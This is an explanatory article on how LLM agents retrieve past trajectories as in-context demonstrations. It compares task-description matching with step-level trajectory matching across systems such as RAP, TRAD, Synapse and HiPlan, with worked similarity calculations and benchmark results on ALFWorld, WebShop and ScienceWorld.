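# Retrieving past demonstrations as memory for LLM agents: matching on trajectories and matching on text

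## What does it mean for an LLM agent to remember past demonstrations?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. An LLM agent is software that gives such a model an instruction, carries out the actions the model writes, and feeds the results back to it. These agents operate websites, write and run code, and do household chores in text simulations.

By default, an agent starts every task with no record of earlier ones, because running a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training. An agent that found its way through a shop's returns page yesterday has to find it again today. One remedy is for the software around the model to save a record of each finished task and, when a new task arrives, copy the most similar records into the prompt, the text that the model receives. "Memory" here usually means only this saving and copying.

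### The agent loop

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, set out the loop in a form that fits most systems in this field. A task begins with an instruction in words, such as "put a hot potato on the counter". The environment, meaning the game or website in which the agent works, supplies an observation: a list of the furniture in a kitchen, say. The model writes an action ("go to fridge 1"), the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or the agent runs out of steps. The record of one such attempt is a trajectory:

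τ = (I, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ)

Here I is the instruction, each o is an observation, and each a is an action. At step t, the agent has only the history so far, hₜ = (I, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). A trajectory, or a piece of one, becomes a demonstration when the software places it in the prompt as an example to follow. The software searches a collection called a trajectory store.

The potato task is typical of ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a household. The game has six types of task, including heating an object and putting it somewhere, cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. A single game can have more than 50 locations, and an attempt either succeeds or fails. The official test tasks are of the same six types as the training tasks, which makes them easy for a model with some training on the game. After Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned a small model,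 Qwen 2.5-7B, on the training tasks, it completed 94.1% of the test tasks. They therefore also split the types into an easy group and a hard group (heating, cooling, and placing two objects) to test agents on types of task absent from training.

Researchers differ in what they show the model, even within one game. The ALFWorld prompt in *TrajEvolve* (2026) contains the task, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of all currently valid actions. Ferraz and colleagues omit the list and give only general templates such as "go to [receptacle]", because a list of valid actions gives away part of the solution. Two papers can therefore report very different ALFWorld scores for reasons unrelated to memory.

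### Why examples change what a frozen model does

A frozen model's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can still change because it computes a probability for each possible next action aₜ given all the text in its input hₜ. This is written π(aₜ | hₜ). Adding a block of demonstrations m to the input gives π(aₜ | m, hₜ). The model then applies the same function to a different input, so in general it takes a different action.

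*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made it widely known that models make good use of demonstrations in the prompt. It compared three conditions: an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), one demonstration ("one-shot"), and as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). No condition updated the weights, and larger models benefited more from the examples. Using examples in the prompt this way is usually called in-context learning.

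Its mechanism is only partly understood. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for the standard building block of these models, processing a prompt with context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context after a small adjustment to some of the weights. The adjustment lasts only as long as the context does. The equivalence doesn't explain why the adjustment is so often useful.

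Demonstrations plausibly help agents in simple ways. A demonstration contains the exact wording that the environment accepts as an action. It shows how to break a goal into steps (find the potato, take it, heat it in the microwave, carry it to the counter), and it may show where certain kinds of objects tend to be. Ferraz and colleagues infer these benefits from the finding that retrieved trajectories raised success even when they came from the wrong group of tasks, where the agent could not simply copy a stored solution.

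### Embeddings, cosine similarity and top-K search

To find similar records, the software needs a number for how alike two texts are. It gets one from an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a separate, usually much smaller model computes from a text. Training gives texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

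The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart.

Suppose the store holds three household tasks, and the new task is "put a hot potato on the counter". The vectors below are invented and have three entries, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The new task has the vector (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. Each stored vector has length 7.

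| Stored task | Invented vector | Cosine similarity to the new task |
|---|---|---|
| "heat an egg and put it on the table" | (2, 3, 6) | (2 + 6 + 12) / 21 = 0.95 |
| "put a clean mug on the shelf" | (6, 2, 3) | (6 + 4 + 6) / 21 = 0.76 |
| "examine a book under the desk lamp" | (6, 3, −2) | (6 + 6 − 4) / 21 = 0.38 |

The vector of the new task is the query, and the stored vectors are the keys. Top-K search returns the K items with the highest scores. With K = 1 the agent gets the egg trajectory, and with K = 2 it also gets the mug trajectory. Top-K search sets no minimum score, so if the store lacked the egg task, a search with K = 1 would return the mug trajectory, which shows washing when the new task requires heating.

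Some systems rank by the plain product a · b or by the distance between the two vectors. For vectors scaled to length 1, both give the same order as cosine similarity, since a · b then equals cos(a, b) and the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b). The choice of K matters more in practice because every added trajectory lengthens the prompt. Ferraz and colleagues report that the cost of running the agent grows roughly in line with K.

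### From fixed examples to retrieved ones

The idea of choosing examples by similarity is older than LLM agents. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets of examples for a test of sentiment classification and saw GPT-3's accuracy range from 86.9% to 95.8% depending on the draw. They then tried choosing examples by their embeddings. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46.0% correctly with the ten nearest examples in its prompt and 31.0% with the ten farthest. One of their controls asked whether the search was doing all the work. On film reviews, a program that skipped GPT-3 and copied the labels of the nearest examples scored 50.2%, no better than guessing, while GPT-3 with examples from the same search scored 92.0%. (With an embedding model trained on sentiment, copying did nearly as well as GPT-3, so the answer depends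 on the embedding.)

The first well-known agents used fixed examples. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, alternate between actions and short written thoughts, guided by one or two human-written trajectories in the prompt. For ALFWorld, they annotated three trajectories for each of the six task types and built six prompts per type by pairing these in different orders. The model completed 71% of the games with the best set of prompts and 48% with the worst, and the average was 57%. The choice and order of two demonstrations changed this 2022 model's success rate on the same games by as much as 23 points.

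The demonstrations also always came from the same task type as the game, so in effect a person had done the retrieval in advance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that ReAct's success in ALFWorld came from the close similarity between examples and task, rather than from the interleaved thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, were enough to disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of reasoning, but it is closer to an argument in favour of retrieval, since searching for similar examples supplies that similarity. It also suggests that an agent may perform poorly when the store holds nothing similar.

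*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model write a short reflection on what went wrong after each failed attempt, and includes up to three of these reflections in the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. A ReAct agent with reflections solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld test games over 12 rounds of retries, whereas without them it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. Because the agent had many tries at each game, this result is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one. Reflexion also doesn't carry its memory from one task to another, but *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does. Its agent practises on a set of training tasks, then attempts each new task once, with the most similar past successes and a list of written lessons in the prompt.

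### Three contrasts inside "trajectories versus text"

Designers of agent memory make three separate decisions, which discussions often reduce to a single choice between retrieving trajectories and retrieving by text.

One way retrieval methods differ is in what the search compares. Task-description matching compares the wording of the new instruction with the instructions of past tasks, as in the potato example. Trajectory matching compares actions, observations or partial trajectories. The two methods can rank the same past tasks differently. Suppose the agent has looked in the fridge and on the table and found no potato. The lamp task came last in the ranking above, but its trajectory may contain a search through one drawer after another, which is what the agent needs now. Because the situation keeps changing, trajectory matching often goes with dynamic retrieval, which searches again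 as the task proceeds, whereas task-description matching suits static retrieval, which searches once at the start.

Matching on trajectories overlaps with matching on text. A trajectory begins with its instruction, so a key computed from a whole trajectory includes the task wording. At the first step, a query built from the agent's history contains only the instruction and one observation. This kind of trajectory matching adds information to the task description rather than replacing it.

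What the agent receives is a separate choice from how the search finds it. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) matches on task descriptions and details such as the website's name, but gives the agent complete trajectories of observations and actions. It therefore counts as "text" by what it matches on and "trajectory" by what it delivers. Other systems deliver a summary, like the reflections in Reflexion or the workflows of Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which are routines written as text with placeholders for the specifics. Others deliver code. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) describes HELPER, a household agent that stores sentences paired with Python programs. It finds the sentences nearest to a new request and puts their programs in the prompt, and the model writes a new program modeled on them. In SkillWeaver, the agent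 can instead call a stored program directly as a single action.

The last decision is whether to match on text, images or both. *JARVIS-1* (2023), an agent for the game Minecraft, stores each memory under a key that combines the task with the situation at the time, in both words and images. *RAP* (Kagaya, Thong and colleagues, 2024), which matches on actions and observations, uses one embedding model for text and another for camera images. But in a text game or on a web page in text form, actions and observations are themselves text, and trajectory matching usually runs on the same text embeddings as task-description matching. Ferraz and colleagues use a single text-embedding model for both, after converting the trajectory to a structured text file. In such a setting, "text-only retrieval" is a useful label only if it means that the search uses only the task description.

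### Experience and documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the widely used technique of looking up passages and adding them to a prompt, also uses embeddings and top-K search, but it retrieves documents to supply facts for an answer, while an agent retrieves past trajectories as precedents for its actions. Ferraz and colleagues borrow terms from psychology to compare a document collection to semantic memory (general knowledge) and a trajectory store to episodic memory (particular events). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, add procedural memory, which covers reusable skills, routines and workflows. Wei and colleagues coined the name ExpRAG in 2025 for retrieving full past trajectories into the prompt, and Ferraz and colleagues adopted it.

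Unlike a relevant passage, a relevant trajectory almost never contains the answer. For example, it may show an agent finding a potato in a different drawer in another kitchen, so the model has to work out which parts of the trajectory still apply. Trajectories can also record failures, which may be worth keeping. Ferraz and colleagues store failed attempts alongside successful ones and label the two groups in the prompt.

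### The other test environments

ScienceWorld is a text game based on an elementary-school science curriculum. Its 30 kinds of task, grouped into ten topics, include boiling a substance, testing whether a material conducts electricity and working out how plants inherit traits. The game awards partial scores, but Ferraz and colleagues count only complete solutions as successes. ScienceWorld is harder than ALFWorld for most agents, and some of its tasks need far more steps than any ALFWorld task. Ferraz and colleagues allow up to 150 actions for the genetics tasks, compared with 50 for an ALFWorld game.

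WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 written requests, such as one for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price under $140. A purchase succeeds only if it meets every requirement, and human experts met this standard 59.6% of the time, according to Yao and colleagues. WebArena, released in 2023, is closer to ordinary office and web work. It consists of working copies of several kinds of site, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service, and checks whether the agent achieved the requested result.

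Mind2Web also covers real websites across many domains, but it is a fixed set of recordings. The model receives a page and the correct actions up to that point and predicts the next action, so Zheng and colleagues report the share of correct steps. An early mistake on Mind2Web affects only that step, because the next prompt contains the correct history, whereas on WebArena or ALFWorld the agent has to continue from the state its mistake produced.

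## How does an agent find a past trajectory that fits the present step?

With static retrieval, an agent uses the same examples whether it is looking for the potato or already standing at the microwave. Kagaya and colleagues designed RAP (Retrieval-Augmented Planning) so that the examples change with the situation. They released it in February 2024, and it appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. RAP is a useful example because it specifies what the agent searches with, what the search compares, and how much of a matching trajectory the agent sees.

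### The four parts of RAP

RAP has a memory, a reasoner, a retriever and an executor. The memory is a trajectory store that holds only successful attempts. Each entry, which Kagaya and colleagues call a log, has three fields:

L = (T, p, τ)

T is the task, p is an overall plan, and τ is the trajectory, including any short plans the model wrote along the way. In the robot simulations, the observations are images from a fixed camera.

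The reasoner and the executor are both language models, and the retriever is a program that computes similarities. They work together in a loop:

1. The reasoner reads the task, say "put some watch on safe", and writes an overall plan: find and take a watch, then put it on the safe. The retriever makes a first search of the memory.
2. The executor receives the task, the plan, the retrieved examples and the recent part of the current trajectory. It writes either an action or an action plan, which is a short thought about what to do next.
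3. If it writes an action, the environment carries it out and returns an observation.
4. If it writes an action plan, the reasoner turns the plan into a retrieval key, and the retriever searches again. The new examples replace the old ones.

RAP searches at the start of a task and again whenever the model writes an action plan, rather than at every step. The run ends when the task succeeds or the agent reaches the step limit, which is 50 in ALFWorld. In one game, "put a mug in desk", the agent finished in six turns, two of which were action plans, so the retriever ran three times.

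### From an action plan to a retrieval key

An unedited action plan makes a poor query. The model might write that it needs to find a watch, that watches tend to be in cabinets or drawers, and that it will start with cabinet 1. An embedding of all of this would reflect the cabinets and drawers as well as the watch. The reasoner therefore shortens the plan, guided by fourteen worked examples in its prompt.

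Its key contains the object when the agent is looking for something ("search: watch") and only the verb when the agent is about to handle something ("action: heat"). A plan to heat an apple can therefore match a log in which an agent heated bread, which is useful because the procedure is the same. A search key has to keep the object because a log about finding bread is little help in deciding where to look for a watch.

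The form of the key also determines which part of a log the retriever compares it with. It compares search keys with the observations, because these record where things turned up ("On the shelf 6, you see a vase 2"), and action keys with the actions.

### The scoring rule

The score of a log L for the agent's current state S is a weighted sum of three similarities:

Score(S, L) = w_t · sim(T, T_L) + w_p · sim(p, p_L) + w_k · sim(k, τ_L)

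The first term compares the two tasks, the second compares the overall plans, and the third compares the retrieval key k with the logged trajectory. All three use cosine similarity between embeddings. Because a trajectory has many steps and the key is a single short phrase, the third term takes the best match among the steps:

- for a search key, sim(k, τ_L) = max over j of cos(k, o_j), where the o_j are the log's observations;
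- for an action key, sim(k, τ_L) = max over j of cos(k, a_j), where the a_j are the log's actions.

In the robot simulations, the key is the current camera image, and the retriever compares it with the images in the log.

The weights depend on the environment, and the task term gets more weight when there are only a few kinds of task. In the extreme case, a simulated kitchen with five tasks, RAP retrieves only logs of the same task.

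Taking the maximum means one relevant step is enough for a high score on this term, however many irrelevant steps surround it. This also favors long logs, because an extra step can raise the maximum but never lower it. A long, wandering attempt that happens to pass a watch scores as well on this term as a short one that goes straight to it.

### One retrieval by hand

Suppose the agent has to put a watch on the safe, has just written that it needs to find a watch, and has the key "search: watch". The memory holds two logs. In log A, an agent put a vase in a safe. In log B, an agent examined a book under a desk lamp. While looking for the book, it opened a drawer that contained a watch. The similarities below are invented, and so are the weights of 0.25 for the task, 0.25 for the plan and 0.5 for the key.

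| | Log A (vase in safe) | Log B (book under lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| Task similarity | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Plan similarity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Key against each observation | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.90, 0.25 |
| Highest of these | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.20 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.575 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.65 |

On task and plan alone, log A scores higher than log B, with an average of 0.85 against 0.40. The step-level term puts B first because B records where a watch was. B wins only if that term's weight is above about 0.43, assuming the task and plan terms share the remaining weight equally. The result also depends on taking the maximum over the observations. Averaging over them would give step-level scores of 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, and A would win overall by 0.525 to 0.375.

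Now suppose the agent finds the watch and plans to put it on the safe. The key becomes "action: put", and the retriever compares it with the logged actions. Log A contains "put vase 2 in/on safe 1", and log B has no such action. If the best matches are 0.70 for A and 0.35 for B, the scores are 0.775 and 0.375, and A ranks first again.

In practice RAP retrieves several logs at a time, so it would retrieve both from a memory this small. The ranking determines which logs the agent receives only when the memory is much larger than the number of logs retrieved. In ALFWorld, RAP also gives the retriever each task's type, which favours logs like A.

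### Why the agent sees only part of a log

After finding the best-matching step, RAP copies only the steps around it into the prompt. Kagaya and colleagues argue that the rest of a trajectory may distract the model. In ALFWorld, RAP retrieves eight logs for a search key, with five actions on each side of the matching step, and four logs for an action key, with ten on each side. The excerpts therefore take up about the same amount of the prompt in both settings, at most 88 and 84 steps. The executor also sees only a fixed number of recent steps from its own trajectory, which makes the current situation look like the excerpts.

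In one game, the task was to clean a cloth and put it in a cabinet. A ReAct agent, which works from fixed examples, found the cloth and carried it to the sink. When the game reported that there was nothing in the sink basin, the agent concluded that it had no water, went to the toilet instead and failed. The RAP agent got the same message, but it had already searched with the key "action: clean", and a few steps from another cleaning task were enough to show that an empty sink can be used for cleaning. It went ahead with "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1", which worked.

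### What RAP achieved

Kagaya and colleagues compared RAP with ReAct on text tasks. On robot tasks, they compared it with the same vision-language models without retrieval. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Test | Model | Without RAP | With RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | GPT-3.5 | 52.2 | 85.8 |
| ALFWorld, 134 games | GPT-4 | 85.8 | 94.8 |
| ALFWorld, 134 games | Llama 2 13B | 36.6 | 53.0 |
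| WebShop, 100 requests | GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| WebShop, 100 requests | Llama 2 13B | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Franka Kitchen (robot arm) | LLaVA | 43.4 | 61.6 |
| Franka Kitchen (robot arm) | CogVLM | 44.2 | 56.9 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | LLaVA | 65.4 | 79.2 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | CogVLM | 61.5 | 68.8 |

These are 2024 results, and newer models have since replaced every model in the table.

On the text tasks, both agents had up to three trials at each game or request. RAP's memory grew from the successes of earlier trials, so an agent that lost a game in the first trial could draw on the games it had won when it tried again. This differs from recalling earlier work on a new task. Part of RAP's lead may also come from how the retries worked. Kagaya and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output for the same input. A ReAct agent that retries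 a lost game is therefore likely to act much as it did before, whereas RAP's growing memory changes the prompt.

Kagaya and colleagues also ran a single-trial test, which removes this complication. They filled the memory from 1,000 ALFWorld training tasks and gave GPT-3.5 one attempt at each test game. It completed 63.4% of the games with the memory and 44.0% without it. This 19.4-point gain is smaller than the 33.6 points in the table, but it is better evidence that past successes help on new games. With both the training memory and three trials, the agent completed 91.0%.

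RAP also outperformed Reflexion, which retries with written notes on its failures and reached 74.6% with GPT-3.5 and three trials. Versions of RAP that searched only actions or only observations came within four points of the full system's 85.8%. RAP did not help on the 17 games that require placing two objects, where GPT-4's success rate fell from 94.1% to 88.2%, a difference of one game, and Llama 2's stayed at 17.6%.

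In WebShop, the right click depends on the customer's request, so a log in which an agent bought a red shirt is no reason to choose red now. For this benchmark, RAP therefore also considers how each stored action relates to the request it served, and prompts the model to relate its next action to the present request in the same way. When a customer asked for foundation in the shade "mn4", the ReAct agent chose "lw2" and the RAP agent chose "mn4". The 13-point gain with GPT-3.5 amounts to 13 requests out of 100. The gain with Llama 2 amounts to five, which is small enough to be chance.

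Each robot benchmark had five tasks seen from two camera positions, with 50 runs of every combination. The vision-language model wrote the plan, and a small network that Kagaya and colleagues had trained on 25 demonstrations per task converted it into movements. In the kitchen benchmark, the search covered only logs of the same task, so the gains there show that past images of a task helped the model plan that task again, but they don't show transfer between tasks.

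### Whole trajectories or single steps

Zheng and colleagues took the opposite view of how much to show. Synapse shows the agent whole trajectories because, they argued, high-level plans and isolated questions about the next step leave out how an attempt unfolds. It searches once, before the first action. For MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated web tasks such as handling an email inbox, the query is an embedding of the task description and the starting page. Synapse finds the three nearest entries in memory and gives the agent all the demonstrations for the task that occurs most often among them. If two entries belong to a date-entry task and one to a button-clicking task, the agent gets the date-entry demonstrations. With demonstrations from 48 tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged a 99.2% success rate across 64 tasks.

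Real web pages are long, so they have to be shortened drastically before a prompt can hold several whole trajectories. On Mind2Web, Synapse kept the five elements of the current page that a small model ranked highest, and the top three from each earlier page. MindAct, the previous leading agent, had kept 50. Only 53% of the shortened pages still contained the correct element, compared with 86% when 50 were kept, but GPT-3.5 chose more correct steps.

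The search itself contributed less. Compared with fixed trajectories, retrieved ones raised the share of correct steps by 1.4 points on new tasks from familiar websites, 1.5 points on unfamiliar websites and 0.2 points in unfamiliar domains. The average distance between the new task and the retrieved examples rose across these tests, from 17.0 to 24.3 to 32.9, and the store had no close examples for the last one. AWM later used Synapse as a baseline for its written workflows.

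Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *TRAD* that retrieving whole trajectories by task description can help too little and can also do harm. Two tasks with similar instructions may need entirely different clicks. Even in a well-chosen trajectory, most steps are irrelevant to the present decision, and models tend to copy whatever is in their prompt. TRAD therefore retrieves individual steps, using the agent's thoughts as both queries and keys.

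Before TRAD runs, people write thoughts for the steps of a few expert trajectories, and a language model, given the correct action for each step, writes them for the rest of the store. When the agent faces a new task, TRAD first retrieves whole trajectories, as Synapse does, but only to help the model write a thought about its current state. TRAD then embeds this thought, compares it with every stored thought by cosine similarity, and selects the top K steps, each from a different trajectory.

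This comparison is mismatched because the stored thoughts were written with the right answer in view and the agent's thought was not. TRAD compensates by adding the neighbours of each retrieved step and labelling their positions, with 0 for the match, −1 for the step before it and 1 for the step after. It can also include a few of the agent's own previous steps, so that the current situation has the same form as the examples. On Mind2Web with GPT-3.5, TRAD got 28.0% of steps right with the neighbouring steps and 24.5% without them, while Synapse got 26.6%. Following steps helped more than preceding ones, probably because the thoughts already summarise what came before.

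In one Mind2Web task, the agent had to look up pollutants in New York City, and the correct next action was to type the city's name. Synapse retrieved three trajectories that involved New York, but in two of them the user clicked a link or button instead, and the agent failed to type the right text. TRAD's thought was also wrong, but TRAD used it only to search, so it still found steps in which someone typed "New York" into a box, and the agent copied them correctly.

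On ALFWorld with GPT-4, TRAD completed 96.8% of games, averaged over three runs. Synapse completed 89.6%, or 93.8% when it also wrote thoughts. The fairest comparison is with the version that wrote thoughts, which TRAD beat by three points, or about four games. Zhou and colleagues also deployed TRAD at an insurance company, with 100 expert trajectories for each of four websites. It raised the average success rate on unseen office tasks from 65.0% to 92.5%, though with only 20 tasks per website.

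Later systems often skip the thought and search with the agent's history. *Self-Guided Function Calling in Large Language Models via Stepwise Experience Recall* (2025) does this at each step for agents that call software tools while talking to a user, and an evaluator adds new successes to the store. Ferraz and colleagues likewise build a text query from the current context at each step. Skipping the thought saves a model call and avoids errors in the thought, but the query includes everything in the history, relevant or not.

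### Sub-goals and scenes as queries

The store may contain nothing like a long task as a whole but many trajectories that resemble its parts. *JARVIS-1* handles this in Minecraft by reasoning backward from the goal. To craft an enchanting table, a player needs a book, diamonds and obsidian, so the model lists these as sub-goals, works out what each one requires, down to a fixed depth, and uses the sub-goals as text queries.

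A Minecraft player can make a bed with wool from sheep or string from spiders, and the better plan depends on what is nearby. JARVIS-1 may therefore store several successful plans for the same task, each with the scene in which the agent made it. To retrieve a plan, it first compares the query text with the stored task names using CLIP, a model that produces embeddings for both text and images. It discards entries below a minimum similarity, then ranks the rest by how closely their scenes resemble the current view. Unlike plain top-K search, this can return nothing when the store has no suitable task. The agent receives the stored plan rather than a sequence of individual actions.

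On a subset of the Minecraft tasks, adding the backward reasoning to a search by the instruction's text improved the results, and adding the scene and the player's inventory and location improved them further. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) also searches by scene, but it represents the objects around the agent and their relations as a graph and searches with an embedding of that graph during the task. An agent making a burger can retrieve the cutting sequence from an earlier sandwich-making task, and the language model decides whether to use it.

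Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPlan*, search at both the task and sub-goal levels. They argue that single actions depend too much on their original context to be reusable, and that whole trajectories contain too much detail. They instead use milestones, which are stretches of trajectory that each accomplish one sub-goal, such as picking up the soap. GPT-4o divided 500 successful ALFWorld trajectories into milestones and wrote a short description of each. On average, a trajectory had 5.9 milestones, each with 1.8 actions.

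At the start of a task, HiPlan compares instructions to find the two most similar past tasks, and the model uses their milestones to write a guide for the new one. At each step, HiPlan uses the current milestone's description to retrieve two similar milestones from different trajectories, along with the actions that completed them. From these and the history so far, the model writes a hint that describes the agent's progress, what remains before the milestone is complete, and any mistake to correct. The same model then chooses the action.

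Although the software repeats the search at every step, the query changes only when the milestone does, so most of the adaptation to new observations happens in the hint. The method requires an additional model call before each action. The agent also still receives the two whole trajectories from the first search, which seems at odds with the argument that whole trajectories are too noisy.

Li and colleagues tested HiPlan with Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral.

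| Success rate (%) | ReAct | TRAD | HiPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Mixtral | 59 | 78 | 82 |
| ALFWorld, LLaMA 3.3 | 50 | 79 | 94 |
| WebShop, Mixtral | 19 | 4 | 36 |
| WebShop, LLaMA 3.3 | 8 | 14 | 40 |

TRAD's 4% on WebShop suggests that retrieving individual steps from other people's shopping sessions can be worse than retrieving nothing. But Zhou and colleagues never tested TRAD on WebShop. Li and colleagues adapted it themselves, and a weak adaptation could explain part of the result. The ALFWorld comparison is more informative because it uses the original TRAD code, and there HiPlan leads by 4 to 15 points. That lead combines the effects of the guide, the hints and the milestone search. Removing the retrieved milestones while keeping the hints lowered performance on both benchmarks with both models, so the search contributes.

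Searching by milestone can fail because the model may misjudge when a milestone is complete. Given the task "put a cool tomato in the microwave", one agent skipped the cooling even though its guide listed it as a milestone. After such a mistake, the agent's later searches are all for the wrong part of the task. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), the agent first splits the task into subtasks, then carries out each one separately with trajectories of similar subtasks in the prompt. The examples stay the same throughout a subtask, and different subtasks can use examples from different past tasks.

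## Does matching on actions and observations beat matching on the task description?

The evidence so far doesn't show that matching on actions and observations beats matching on the task description. RAP, TRAD and HiPlan all search with something more specific than the wording of the task, and all three have beaten simpler agents on ALFWorld, but each also differs from those agents in other ways. In experiments that come close to changing only the search, the differences have been small or mixed.

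### The comparisons inside RAP

RAP's retriever normally switches between searching stored observations and searching stored actions. Kagaya and colleagues also tested versions that searched only one of the two. Another version replaced ALFWorld's text observations with images of the scene and used CLIP to compare the text key with them. Every version ran on GPT-3.5 with up to three trials per game.

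| Version | Success rate (%) | Games won, out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (fixed examples) | 52.2 | 70 |
| RAP, actions only | 82.1 | 110 |
| RAP, observations only | 84.3 | 113 |
| RAP, switching between the two | 85.8 | 115 |
| RAP, images in place of text observations | 86.6 | 116 |

Kagaya and colleagues conclude that switching helps and that images may allow better retrieval than text. The game counts are too close to support either conclusion. The image version and the full method differ by one game, and the best and worst versions of RAP differ by six. If an agent had an 85% chance of winning each of the 134 games, its total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about four games (√(134 × 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 4.1).

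The table also has no version that searches by task description alone, which would mean setting the weight of the step-level term in RAP's scoring rule to zero. All four versions kept the terms for the task and the overall plan, and the retriever also received the task type. The 45-game gap between RAP and ReAct could therefore come mostly from having a memory of similar tasks, with the step-level key adding little.

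RAP uses the key both to help choose a log and to find the step around which it cuts the excerpt that the agent sees. The missing version, without the key, would need another rule for cutting excerpts, so it would change both which logs the agent receives and which parts of them. A cleaner test would choose logs by task description and use the key only to find the excerpt.

The WebShop ablation has the same gap, and its differences are even smaller. On 100 requests with Llama 2 13B, ReAct completed 31. RAP completed 33 when it searched by actions, and also 33 when it searched by both actions and observations. It completed 34 when it considered how each stored action related to the request behind it, 35 when it considered the product category, and 36 with all of these together. WebShop also gives partial credit for purchases that meet some of the requirements, and the average score rose from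 68.6% with action search to 71.1% with the full method. The product category was the single addition that helped most, though it added only two completed requests. Because the category is a property of the customer's request, using it made the search more like task-description matching.

Two systems from the previous section come closer to the missing comparison. JARVIS-1 did better when its search used more than the instruction's text, but the scene probably matters more in Minecraft, where the best plan can depend on it, than in ALFWorld. TRAD completed about four more ALFWorld games than Synapse, but that may be as much because it gives the agent single steps instead of whole trajectories as because of its search.

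### One search at the start against a search at every step

Ferraz and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave the same frozen model demonstrations from the same store, retrieved in two ways. Static retrieval compared the new instruction with the stored instructions once, before the first action. Dynamic retrieval searched again at every step, comparing an embedding of the history so far, written as JSON, with an embedding of each complete stored trajectory. The K best matches then replaced the previous demonstrations in the prompt.

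The model was Ministral 3-8B, a small open model from Mistral. The ALFWorld store held 3,553 trajectories and the ScienceWorld store 3,589, all from scripted experts that come with the games. Ferraz and colleagues ran each condition with three random seeds, which changed details such as object locations. The table shows average success rates in percent with four demonstrations in the prompt. The easy and hard groups are the same as in the first section, and the hard ALFWorld tasks are heating, cooling and placing two objects.

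| Test tasks | Task description, searched once | Partial trajectory, searched at every step |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, easy (73 games) | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| ALFWorld, hard (61 games) | 65.0 | 55.7 |
| ALFWorld, all | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| ScienceWorld, easy (85 tasks) | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| ScienceWorld, hard (64 tasks) | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| ScienceWorld, all | 33.6 | 35.2 |

Without any demonstrations, the model completed 4.5% of the ALFWorld games and 10.4% of the ScienceWorld tasks. Both searches did far better, and the choice between them made little difference to the totals. The 1.7-point gap between them on ScienceWorld is smaller than the standard deviation of the static runs across seeds (2.1).

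The ALFWorld tie combines a gain of about five games in the easy group with a loss of nearly six in the hard group. The loss is less likely to be noise than the ScienceWorld gap, but it is still uncertain because the static result for hard tasks had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the three seeds.

Ferraz and colleagues repeated the comparison with six other small models. These are their overall success rates with the full store and four demonstrations.

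| Model | ALFWorld, static | ALFWorld, dynamic | ScienceWorld, static | ScienceWorld, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.9 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.0 | 8.2 | 19.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 25.4 | 20.1 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 83.6 | 76.9 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 81.3 | 68.7 | 23.5 | 27.5 |

On ALFWorld, dynamic retrieval did not beat static retrieval with any of these models. On ScienceWorld, it was ahead with five of the six, but by only two to six tasks out of 149. Both patterns reversed when the prompt held a single demonstration. Dynamic retrieval was then ahead on ALFWorld with five of seven models, now including Ministral, and behind on ScienceWorld with four of the five models that have results for both methods. Results from one game at one setting could therefore favor either method.

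Some of the drops were large. With two demonstrations, Qwen 2.5-7B completed 82.8% of ALFWorld games under static retrieval and 73.1% under dynamic retrieval. On the hard group, it fell from 50 of 61 games to 38. Ferraz and colleagues treat this model's ALFWorld scores with caution because they suspect its training data included ALFWorld or something very similar. It completed 29.9% of the games with no demonstrations, while Qwen 2.5-7B-1M, a version with further training on long inputs, completed 5.2%. But the 1M version also did worse with dynamic retrieval, so this possible exposure doesn't explain the drop.

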